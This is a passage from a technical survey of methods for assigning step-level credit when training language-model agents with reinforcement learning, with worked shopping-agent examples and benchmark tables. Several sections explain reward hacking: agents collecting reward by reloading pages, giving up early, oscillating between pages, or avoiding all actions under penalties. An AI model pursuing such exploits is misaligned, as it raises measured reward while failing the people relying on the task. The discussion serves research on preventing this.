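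*Divergent Paths* (2026) also stops runs that look very likely to succeed. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of runs on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and saved 20% of the steps. Its predictions were somewhat overconfident, as only 84% of them were right in the stopped runs. Stopping on predicted success makes sense when a developer only wants to estimate an agent's success rate, but not when a user needs the task finished.

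The saved compute can pay for a second attempt. Wang and colleagues built a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that reads the issue and the last eight steps. They trained it partly on how many of the failing tests the agent's code already passed at each point. With the threshold set to stop 5% of successful runs, it saved 20.4% of the Qwen3.6-27B agent's tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. They then set the threshold to stop 25% of successful runs and restarted every stopped run with the same agent:

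| What happens after an alarm | Issues resolved | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 66.6% | – |
| Restart from scratch | 66.8% | +18.2% |
| Restart with the old code changes available | 71.8% | +43.8% |

Restarting from scratch gained almost nothing because the new attempts failed on 27.5% of the issues that the stopped runs would have solved. When the new attempts could inspect the old code changes and apply or ignore them, they failed on 8.8% of those issues. The agent received no written advice or help from a stronger model, so the 5-point advantage over restarting from scratch came from the saved work and from letting the stopped run finish its current edits.

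### When to stop sampling candidates

The remaining option is to spend more compute on the next step, by sampling further candidates before executing one. Let m be the score of the best candidate so far, X the unknown score of the next one, and c the cost of sampling it. Stopping now gives m. Taking one more sample gives the better of m and X, minus c. Sampling again is worthwhile when

E[max(m, X)] − c > m

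Subtracting m from both sides gives the rule: sample again only while the expected improvement exceeds the cost.

E[max(X − m, 0)] > c

The threshold τ is the value of m at which the two sides are equal. The agent only needs to look one sample ahead if all candidates come from the same known distribution and it can keep the best one. The best score never falls, so if another sample isn't worth taking now, it won't be later. This rule is a special case of Weitzman's solution to the "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best one.

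Suppose a new candidate scores 0.8 with probability 0.25 and 0.4 otherwise, and each sample costs 0.05. If the best score so far is m, between 0.4 and 0.8, only a candidate with 0.8 would improve on it:

0.25 × (0.8 − τ) = 0.05, so τ = 0.6

If the agent's best result so far is 0.4, the expected improvement from another sample is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, twice the 0.05 deducted per sample, so it should sample again. It should stop once it finds a 0.8, which takes four samples on average and gives an average net result of 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.6. The best fixed number of samples is three, which gives an average net result of only 0.48 because the agent sometimes keeps sampling after finding a 0.8 and sometimes stops before finding one.

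The rule samples more where candidates differ in value, which isn't always where values are low. If every available action is worth 0.3, another sample can't find a better one. On the shopping agent's search results page, if the canvas shoe is worth 0.3 and every other link is worth 0.9, the threshold with the same penalty per sample is 0.8, so an agent that has only proposed the canvas shoe should sample again.

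The rule compares a difference in scores with a cost, so the scores have to be on the right scale. Suppose a scorer gives the good candidates 0.55 instead of 0.8 and the others 0.45 instead of 0.4. It still ranks every pair correctly, so best-of-N would make the same choices. But the expected improvement now appears to be 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, which is less than the cost, so the agent accepts the first candidate and its net result falls from 0.6 to 0.45. A scorer that exaggerates differences makes the agent pay for samples that aren't worth it. The cost must also be in the same unit as the scores. If a successful order is worth $2 and a sample costs 10 cents, c is 0.05.

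In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown and changes from prompt to prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates the threshold from the samples seen so far and sets it slightly high to avoid stopping too early. It also rescales each score against the estimated 99th percentile of scores for the same prompt, which makes scores comparable between prompts but doesn't turn them into probabilities of success. On chat replies, the method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer samples.

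Cinquin and colleagues applied the stopping rule to the steps of mathematical solutions, using PRM scores as values. With a penalty of 0.05 per sample, the rule reached 70.5% accuracy, below the 72.7% of best-of-eight. Always taking the best of six candidates at each step gave 71.6%, and the best of 20 gave 71.2%, so sampling more candidates didn't help. A stopping rule can't make up for this PRM's weak early scores. Before using such a rule, a developer should group past candidates by score, measure how often each group led to success, and replace each raw score with its group's success rate.

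## Adding step rewards to the training objective

A step score can also be added to the agent's training reward, so that the agent learns to repeat whatever scores highly.

Using the raw step values as rewards, the most obvious approach, can favor runs with wasted steps or mistakes. In the sneaker run, the values after the four steps are 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, so the total reward is 2.6. If the agent reloads the page with the waterproof shoe before buying it, the value stays at 0.7 and the order is no better, but the total rises to 3.3. Raw values even favor the mistake with the canvas shoe, since an agent that opens a good link straight away and buys the shoe gets only 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.5.

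This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Rewarding each step by the change in value prevents this exploit. The four steps then receive +0.1, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.3, and reloading the page receives nothing.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add this bonus to the reward for each step:

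F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Here γ is the discount factor of the training objective, or 1 if later rewards count in full. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potentials in between cancel, just as the intermediate values do in a sum of advantages. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so the expected total of every policy shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. The same argument works from any state along the way. The action value changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and since this deduction is the same for every action, the ranking of actions and their advantages don't change.

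In the sneaker run, with value as the potential and γ = 1, the bonuses are +0.1, −0.3, +0.4 and −0.7. The last step also receives the reward of 1 for a correct order, so its total is +0.3.

Without the −0.7 at the end, the agent can get more reward by stopping early. Suppose the trainer sets the potential to zero after a purchase but not when the agent gives up. The page with the waterproof shoe has a true value of 0.7, but the scorer slightly overestimates it at 0.8. An agent that gives up there keeps the 0.8, for a total of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An agent that carries on gets 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average, so training would teach the agent to give up after finding the right shoe.

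The step rewards also have to use the same discount factor as the objective. If the objective uses γ = 0.95 but the trainer rewards each step with the undiscounted difference in score between pages, an agent can collect reward by moving back and forth between the canvas page and the waterproof page. It gains 0.4 on the way up. The loss on the way back comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and each round trip yields a small net gain.

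Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of a different form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

### Safe bonuses that don't help

The guarantee holds for any potential, even one made of random numbers, so it doesn't show whether a bonus will speed up learning. Li and Shi (2026) stress this difference between safe and useful rewards in *RLVP*. They also cite a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial value estimates. GRPO has no value estimates, so shaping can't help it in this way.

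In GRPO, potential-based shaping may have no effect. All runs in a group start from the same state, so if the trainer sums each run's rewards before comparing runs, shaping lowers every total, and therefore the group's mean, by the same 0.5. The advantages don't change, and a group in which every run fails still produces no update. The bonuses can affect training only if the trainer credits them to individual steps, or gives up the strict guarantee and lets failed runs keep part of their shaping reward.

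### PURE: the lowest score instead of the sum

Many scorers rate the quality of a step and not the value of a state, and trainers have often simply added up these ratings. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this can make training collapse. Their alternative, PURE, replaces the sum of future rewards with the lowest one:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_T)

The table compares three ways of turning the values in the shopping example into a total for the run:

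| Total for the run | Run with the canvas shoe | Same run with one reload | Direct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Sum of changes in value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Scoring by the lowest value gives no credit for reloading and ranks the direct run first. The sum of changes is the same for all three runs because they all end in a correct order. In Cinquin and colleagues' comparison of ways to rank finished solutions, the lowest score also did better than the sum.

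The minimum suits mathematics, where one invalid line can ruin a proof, but it suits agents less well because they can often repair a mistake. In the run with the canvas shoe, the four steps get returns of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The recovery steps get high returns, but the sensible opening search gets the same low return as the bad click after it. If a scorer wrongly gave a low score to a necessary detour, such as logging in, it would also lower the return of every earlier step.

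### Keeping the step score tied to the outcome

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, ran into the same instability with agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their scorer rates each search from 0 to 1 on criteria such as relevance and correctness. Their remedy combines this rating, pₜ, with the outcome R (1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise):

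rₜ = pₜ + R − 1

A search rated 0.8 earns 0.8 in a successful run and −0.2 in a failed one, so no search in a failed run can earn a positive reward. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on three sets of questions, for agents with 3 billion parameters:

| Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (Search-R1) | 42.9% |
| Outcome and raw step scores | 38.4% |
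| Outcome and step scores, rescaled to match the outcome | 43.6% |
| Sum of step scores added to the final reward | 44.6% |
| Step scores tied to the outcome | 49.1% |

Adding the scorer's raw ratings to the training objective made the agent worse than outcome-only training did, but the agent did clearly better than with outcome-only training when Xu and colleagues tied the same scorer's ratings to the outcome. The scorer labelled only 61.3% of steps correctly in a test with two possible labels. The training instability had other causes too, since the reward also declined or collapsed in outcome-only training.

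This formula doesn't have the guarantee of potential-based shaping. An unnecessary search rated 0.7 still receives a reward of 0.7 if the final answer is right. The agent didn't exploit this in the experiment and settled on one search per question, but a longer task would offer more opportunities to do so.

General-purpose judges did worse in the same training setup. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with each of three such judges averaged 32.6% to 34.9% on seven question sets, below all three outcome-only methods (36.0% to 38.1%). With Xu and colleagues' own scorer, the agent averaged 40.0%. Part of the problem was formatting, since two of the judges often failed to return a valid score.

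### RLVP and the variance within a group

Li and Shi start from the fact that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Suppose the reward for a run is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ now stands for the run's total step reward and β is its weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If every run fails or every run succeeds, the first and last terms are zero, and the model can learn only from differences in step reward between runs. If outcomes differ, the covariance also matters. It is positive when successful runs collect more step reward than failed ones, and negative when they collect less.

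For example, suppose four shopping runs all fail, and the shoes on their final pages meet none, none, half and all of the requirements. With β = 0.2, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the GRPO advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. With β = 0.02, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β. Choosing a small β therefore doesn't limit the step reward's influence in groups where every run fails.

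Variance is necessary for learning but not sufficient, because random bonuses would also create variance and the agent would learn nothing useful from them. Li and Shi therefore look for signals that a program can verify. They argue that in most environments, detecting a bad action is much easier than confirming progress. For example, it is easier for a program to check whether an agent phoned someone outside business hours than whether the call helped resolve a billing dispute.

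### Penalties for verifiable mistakes

RLVP uses a set of rules to check each action, given the state before the action. An action gets a penalty if it breaks a rule and a credit if it fulfils a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it. The trainer assigns these penalties and credits to the words that produced the action, and normalizes the penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward.

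The rules cover behaviour that doesn't determine whether the task succeeds, so the outcome reward can't teach it. Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent works through a command line and can do real damage, for instance by deleting a database. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over five training runs:

| Measure | Outcome reward and penalties | Outcome reward only |
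|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent did less. The success rates are too low and too variable to show whether the penalties make the agent solve fewer tasks. An agent that solves most tasks might fail some of them if it avoids shortcuts, and Li and Shi propose testing this next.

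Penalties fail when nothing else rewards the agent for acting. In a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, Li and Shi penalized every proof step that produced an error and gave no other reward. The success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, since an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. Errors are often a normal part of finding a proof, so the penalty discouraged useful attempts as well as bad ones. When a reward for progress was added to the penalty, training still failed in two of three runs. Three kinds of reward without penalties worked in every run.

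Li and Shi conclude that a penalty should target a specific bad action, never a lack of progress, and that the outcome reward should remain the main reason to act. They recommend pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative and checking that the agent sometimes takes that alternative. In one test, writing to a protected file silently did nothing unless the agent had first requested access. The agent never requested access, so a reward for doing so could not take effect, and every method based on rewards alone scored zero. Adding one demonstration to the training solved the problem.

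The rules also have to fit the task. On simulated airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made training collapse, because the agent could obey them by never making the risky calls. Rules that Li and Shi derived from the airline's own policies avoided the collapse but still didn't beat the outcome reward alone. These rules could exclude forbidden changes to a booking, but they couldn't identify which permitted change the customer wanted.

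### Credit for verifiable progress

Some environments can verify progress too. In the proof language Lean, a program checks each step and lists the remaining goals, so Li and Shi gave a reward credit whenever the number of goals fell. They call this credit a potential, but it isn't strictly potential-based shaping, because the credit remains even when the proof fails. That is also why it helps in groups where every attempt fails. Under the formula of Ng and colleagues, the last step would cancel the credit, so all failed attempts would have the same total reward.

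The experiment measured how many training iterations the model needed to prove 90% of a set of algebra theorems. Each row covers five training runs per method, and the averages leave out runs in which training broke down. Muon and AdamW are algorithms for updating the model's parameters.

| Model and optimizer | Iterations with credit | Iterations, outcome only | Breakdowns with credit | Breakdowns, outcome only |
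|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Muon | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 7.0 ± 0.7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 30B, Muon | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 8.5 ± 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30B, AdamW | not tested | 19.2 ± 1.9 | – | 0 of 5 |

The credit made training about 1.6 times as fast and more reliable, but the final success rate was close to 100% with or without it. Repeated runs were needed to measure the speedup. In an earlier pilot with one run per method, the credit appeared to make training 2.4 times as fast, but when Li and Shi repeated the same configuration, training was slower with the credit.

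On software repair, the same idea brought no benefit. The natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that the agent's code now passes. But in two-thirds of the 48 SWE-bench issues Li and Shi looked at, only one test was failing, so this share could only be 0 or 1, just like the outcome. On the remaining issues, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and didn't get any of the failing tests to pass. Every attempt had the same progress score, so the model had nothing to learn from.

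To check for this problem before training, a developer can run the untrained agent several times on each task and see whether the progress scores differ. But passing the check doesn't guarantee better results. In another software experiment, Li and Shi rewarded an 8-billion-parameter agent for running tests and making edits, and penalized it for repeating failed commands. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in the other, partly because the agent was rewarded for them directly. It still solved essentially none of the issues.

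### Replacing the rules with a judge

Rules can't cover everything that matters, so Li and Shi had the agent's own model judge which steps to penalize. On airline tasks where the agent had broken no rules, the judge predicted failure much better than the rules did, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63 against 0.23. But it did not work as a training reward. Over 20 iterations, the average task reward fell from 0.01 to zero with the judge, while it rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward.

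Li and Shi also compared a rule with a judge as the trigger for penalties in a simpler customer-service task. The judge found every violation that the rule found, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Agents trained with the judge's penalties never completed the task, while agents trained with the rule's penalties had an average success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47. They blame the judge's false alarms. But one perfect training run and two complete failures would give the same figure for the rule, and all of these agents trained on penalties alone, which is risky with any detector. The airline result is therefore stronger evidence that a judge can detect failures well and still be a poor source of rewards.

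### RLTR: training only the planner

A language model may judge an agent's work more reliably when asked an easier question. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) splits the agent into a planner, which calls search and code tools, and a summarizer, which writes the answer. Its method, RLTR, trains only the planner. A language model reads the tool calls and judges whether they were complete, meaning that the planner did everything needed to answer the question. The reward is the average of several verdicts, minus penalties for repeated or faulty calls. This single score covers the whole sequence of calls, so it assesses the process but doesn't credit individual steps.

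The reward was tested against 925 runs labelled by hand. The judge's verdicts matched the labels in 74.6% of cases for completeness and 65.3% for the final answer. This judge was a 235-billion-parameter model, but the one used in training had 30 billion, so the rewards during training may have been less accurate.

The table shows the share of correct answers on 855 Chinese questions that require tools. Because the questions have known answers, this is a fairer test than the completeness score that RLTR trains on.

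| Training | 1.7B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, planner and summarizer together | 37.1% | 41.4% |
| Imitation, planner only | 39.4% | 44.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| RLTR | 45.6% | 51.6% |

RLTR beat reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward by about six points with both models. Some of this gain probably comes from training the planner separately, because that alone added two to three points in the imitation stage, before any completeness reward. Training only the planner with a final-answer reward would separate the effect of separate training from that of the completeness reward.

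### Orchard: rewarding good testing habits

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) rewards software agents for checking their own work. A language model judge reads the complete run and scores it on seven criteria. Six of them, with 85% of the weight, cover the tests and checks that the agent wrote or ran, and the seventh covers the fix itself. The judge also sees the official tests and the correct fix, but it is instructed to grade the agent's testing, not how closely the agent's work matches that fix. It lowers the score if the agent ignores an error, but not just because an error appeared. The result is one score per run, as in RLTR.

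These are the results for a 35-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three evaluations:

| Training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 61.4% |
| Outcome reward, with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Outcome reward and imitation of a larger model | 69.3% |
| Rubric reward | 69.7% |

"Balanced groups" means that the trainer keeps sampling, up to a limit, until between three and five of the eight runs in a group succeed. The rubric reward beats this method by 0.6 points, or three issues out of 500, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Peng and colleagues didn't compare training with and without the rubric while keeping everything else the same. The judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training, so the agent learned to do what the rubric rewards, but there is no clear sign that this helped it solve more issues.

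Two other uses of scores in the same project brought larger gains. Using a small value model to choose the best of six finished runs raised the result from 69.7% to 73.0%. The second use was to learn from failed runs. A language model that knew how each run ended estimated the chance of success at each step, and the agent learned to imitate only the stretches where this estimate was rising. In an experiment with another model, adding about 32,000 such failed runs to the same number of successful ones raised the result from 59.3% to 61.2%. Slinko and colleagues saw a similar gain from the acceptable steps of failed runs.

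### What DeepSeek and MiniMax report

In its early 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed PRMs among the methods it had abandoned. According to Li and Shi, DeepSeek considered PRMs "inevitably" open to reward hacking. Xu and colleagues cite the same report's warning that higher step rewards don't necessarily lead to better final results. DeepSeek was judging learned scorers for written reasoning, before most of the agent experiments described here.

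MiniMax, another Chinese developer, uses process rewards in training its M2 series of agent models. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the reward at each step is

rₜ = α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward

The process reward is higher for well-structured reasoning and lower for mixing languages or badly formatted tool calls. The speed reward depends on how long the run took compared with a reference time.

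These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek rejected models that judge whether a reasoning step is good, while most of what MiniMax describes is closer to Li and Shi's penalties for specific mistakes. A program can detect a malformed tool call without judging whether the call was a good idea. MiniMax doesn't explain how it identifies well-structured reasoning, which would be harder to check than a tool call's format and easier to fake.

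MiniMax writes that its process reward substantially improves credit assignment, but gives no results for an otherwise identical model trained without it. The benchmark gains from M2.5 to M2.7 also reflect new data and other changes, so they don't isolate the reward's effect. It is also unclear how the process reward entered the training of M2.5. MiniMax's *Forge*, a post about the training system for that model, describes the process reward in words, but its formula for the advantage contains only the speed and performance terms.

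## Turning step scores into updates for individual steps

Adding a step score to a run's total changes how strongly the trainer reinforces the whole run. To teach the agent that one click was a mistake, the trainer has to apply the score to that click alone, as RLVP does with its penalties.

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, outcome-only training gives all four steps of the sneaker run an advantage of +0.5, including the click on the canvas shoe. The simplest correction adds each step's own advantage with a weight w:

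weightₜ = (R − mean reward of the group) + w × A(sₜ, aₜ)

| Step | Step advantage | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the sneakers | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Opens the canvas shoe | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Follows a link to a waterproof model | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Buys it | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

The update makes the canvas click less probable only if w exceeds 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If the same good search occurs in a run that fails, it gets −0.5 + 0.1w, which is positive only if w exceeds 5.

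Estimated step advantages are too unreliable to use alone, so the trainer also needs the outcome term. It could drop that term if the step advantages were exact. In *RewardFlow*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld's household tasks. The agent succeeded in 7.0% of them with estimated step advantages alone, 59.4% with outcome advantages alone and 75.5% with both weighted equally. Halving either weight lowered the success rate to between 67% and 69%.

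### Comparing turns at the same position

MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO), a method from 2025, applies GRPO's normalization to each turn separately. If rᵢₜ is the score of turn t in run i, then

Aᵢₜ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) + w × (rᵢₜ − mean of the scores at turn t) / (standard deviation of the scores at turn t)

This requires only the scores, but it assumes that turn t in one run is comparable to turn t in another. That is reasonable when every run follows the same script, such as one search followed by one answer.

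Two shopping runs can be in different situations at the same turn. Suppose a second run makes the same search, immediately opens a waterproof shoe and buys it on the third turn, which raises the value from 0.9 to 1.0. That purchase has an advantage of +0.1, while the third turn of the sneaker run, the recovery from the canvas page, has +0.4. If the group contains only these two runs, normalization gives the purchase −1 and the recovery +1, even though the purchase could not have been better. Late turns cause another problem, because when only one run reaches a turn, there is no other score to compare it with.

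### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), also from 2025, avoids this mismatch by comparing only actions taken from the same state:

1. Sample a group of runs for one task.
2. Find the states that occur more than once and collect the actions taken from each.
3. Score each action by the discounted reward that its own run went on to earn.
4. Normalize the scores within each state, and add the usual advantage for the whole run.

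The method uses only runs that the trainer has sampled anyway, so it needs no extra rollouts and no scorer. But each action's score depends on everything that happened later in that run, so a good click gets a bad score if the agent then makes an unrelated mistake.

Feng and colleagues' RewardFlow addresses this by joining all the runs into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each observed action is an arrow to the next state. The method then works backwards from the states where a run succeeded and gives every state a potential:

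Φ(s) = γᵈ, where d is the smallest number of steps from s to a success, or 0 if no path leads to one

The reward for an action is the change in potential, and the trainer normalizes this reward across the actions taken from the same state. Since these actions all start from the same potential, the comparison depends only on the potential of the state each one reaches.

Suppose four runs reach the same page of search results, and γ is 0.9. The table shows the step advantage of each run's next click:

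| What the run does from the search results | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the canvas shoe, follows a link to the waterproof shoe, buys it correctly | +0.89 | −1 |
| Opens the canvas shoe and gives up | −1.00 | −1 |
| Opens the waterproof shoe and buys it correctly | +1.10 | +1 |
| Opens the waterproof shoe and orders the wrong colour | −1.00 | +1 |

GiGPO rewards the first canvas click because that run recovered, and it penalizes the good click in the last run because that run chose the wrong colour. In the graph, the waterproof page is one step from success and has a potential of 0.9. The search results and the canvas page are both two steps away and have a potential of 0.81. Opening the waterproof shoe therefore earns +0.09 in both runs, and opening the canvas shoe earns nothing.

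However, the agent may be unlikely to follow a short path to success. The canvas page and the search results get the same potential, although their values for this agent are 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. In an unpredictable environment, a single lucky transition can also make a poor state look close to success.

Feng and colleagues report these success rates, averaged over three seeds. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets.

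| Benchmark and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 49.5 | 50.8 | 62.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 49.2 | 64.6 | 75.5 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 70.6 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 45.1 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| WebShop, 3B | 49.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| WebShop, 7B | 65.1 | 70.6 | 74.7 |
| Sokoban, 3B | 22.9 | 19.8 | 49.5 |
| Sokoban, 7B | 26.0 | 37.8 | 67.4 |

Building the graph and calculating the rewards took only 1.5 to 2.4 seconds per training step. The gains are largest on Sokoban, where identical board positions recur and the number of moves to a solution is a meaningful distance. When Feng and colleagues replaced the shortest path with an average over paths, the 3B model's success rate on Sokoban fell from 49.5% to 33.6%, but the same change made almost no difference on ALFWorld.

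In a separate ALFWorld experiment, nearly half of RewardFlow's lead over GiGPO came from cleaner data. GiGPO rose from 75.2% to 78.6% when it used RewardFlow's way of identifying states and ignoring invalid actions, while RewardFlow reached 82.8%. The graph also can't help on tasks so hard that every run in a group fails, because no state then has a path to success and all the potentials are zero.

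### When states don't recur

GiGPO's results depend on the task and on who runs it. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists GiGPO's published result on ALFWorld with a 1.5B model as 86.1%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. Feng and colleagues got 50.8% from GiGPO with a model of the same size. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a new method's lead over GiGPO depends partly on how well the new method's developers got GiGPO to work.

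On long web searches, GiGPO often does worse than plain GRPO. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents with both methods. With a 4B model, GiGPO averaged 26.5 over four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 29.5. With a 30B model, the averages were 29.7 and 32.5. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require long searches through a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO led GRPO by 38.2% to 33.3% with a 32B model but trailed by 26.1% to 27.7% with an 8B model. On GAIA, with another small model, GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO scored 34.3%.

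Two search agents rarely have exactly the same text in their context, so most states occur only once and can't be compared. The lack of comparisons explains why GiGPO might not help, but not why it would do harm. Any harm may come from the discount, which gives a higher score to a success that comes sooner. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the 8B agent trained with GiGPO averaged 6.7 turns per question, compared with 10.8 for GRPO, and never opened a document containing the answer.

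Looser matching can help. Feng and colleagues treated search states as the same when their text was similar enough. With this matching and a 3B agent, RewardFlow answered 44.3% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 42.1% for GiGPO. Varying the similarity threshold between 0.80 and 1.00 changed RewardFlow's accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

Yin and colleagues match actions instead of states. Their agent writes summaries of its work and cites the turns that mattered. The trainer matches cited searches that returned mostly the same documents, then multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a weight. The weight is largest for a turn cited in at least two successful runs and no failed ones, and a turn cited only in failed runs gets an extra penalty. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy was 47.0% with the 32B model and 40.6% with the 8B model, compared with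 36.9% and 32.1% for a method that writes summaries but gives every turn equal credit. Without the extra penalties, accuracy fell to 34.9% and 26.5%. These differences are large enough to matter, even though the test set has only 83 questions. Because the weights are always positive, they can't change the sign of an advantage, so a canvas click in a successful run would still become more probable.

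### iStar: a scorer that learns with the agent

A learned scorer can rate an action in a state that never recurs. But as the agent trains, its behaviour moves away from the runs that a fixed scorer was trained on. When Feng and colleagues tested a 1.5B-parameter agent on ALFWorld, GRPO with the best of several fixed scorers reached 48.4%, slightly below the 50.0% of GRPO alone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, keep the scorer up to date by training it alongside the agent. Their method, iStar, uses the implicit rewards described earlier, but it compares the scorer, itself a language model, with the agent's most recent snapshot instead of a fixed original model. The scorer learns from pairs of runs for the same task, one better than the other, by minimizing

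loss = −log σ(sum of rewards in the better run − sum of rewards in the worse run)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The trainer then normalizes the rewards over all the steps in a group and adds them, with a weight, to the outcome advantage.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each run with the average of the others. With 7-billion-parameter agents, iStar raised success on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5% and on a visual version of Sokoban from 86.3% to 91.7%. GiGPO reached 84.1% on WebShop and 85.9% on Sokoban, though iStar's lead on WebShop is within the variation between seeds.

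An ablation shows how much it matters where the reward is applied. These are success rates from a single training run per row:

| Step signal | WebShop | Visual Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None (RLOO) | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards built into the puzzle | – | 87.5 |
| Implicit step rewards, added to the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Implicit rewards for single tokens | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Implicit step rewards, credited to their own steps | 89.1 | 93.0 |

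On WebShop, crediting step rewards to their own steps scored 7.8 points higher than adding them to the outcome reward. The true difference may be smaller, since the same full method averaged 86.5% over three seeds.

The method also works where states never repeat and no program can check the result. In SOTOPIA, two agents hold a conversation and a language model rates, from 0 to 10, how well each achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, which Liu and colleagues wrongly describe as 14% and 48%.

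The main drawback is the memory and compute needed to train a second language model. As with other implicit rewards, the method can also assign credit to the wrong steps. The scorer can't learn from a group in which every run fails, because no run in it is better than the others. It can still rate the steps in those runs using what it has learned from other tasks.

### TRACE: progress towards a known answer

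Tao and colleagues estimate the value of a search agent's state without training a scorer. During training, the correct answer to each question is known. A frozen copy of the original model reads the run up to a given point, and the method measures how much probability the model gives to that answer. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer after k tool calls, plus a small constant (0.1). This is the remaining gap, and the value is the logarithm of how much of it the agent has closed:

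V(Sₖ) = log(d₀ / dₖ)

The credit for one tool call is the change in value, log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁), where d is the remaining gap. Halving the gap always gives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. If the gap is the negative log-probability plus 0.1, a call that cuts the negative log-probability from 0.2 to 0.1 gets log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, while a cut from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only about 0.02.

This scale keeps small fluctuations early in a run, when the model can barely predict the answer, from producing large credits. But it may also give a useful first search almost no credit, because the search only lists links and the answer appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages the credit over the current call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Calls near the end of the run also receive part of the outcome advantage. The trainer multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the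 usual GRPO advantage.

These are the scores of agents trained on the same questions:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4B, average of four benchmarks | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30B, average of four benchmarks | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

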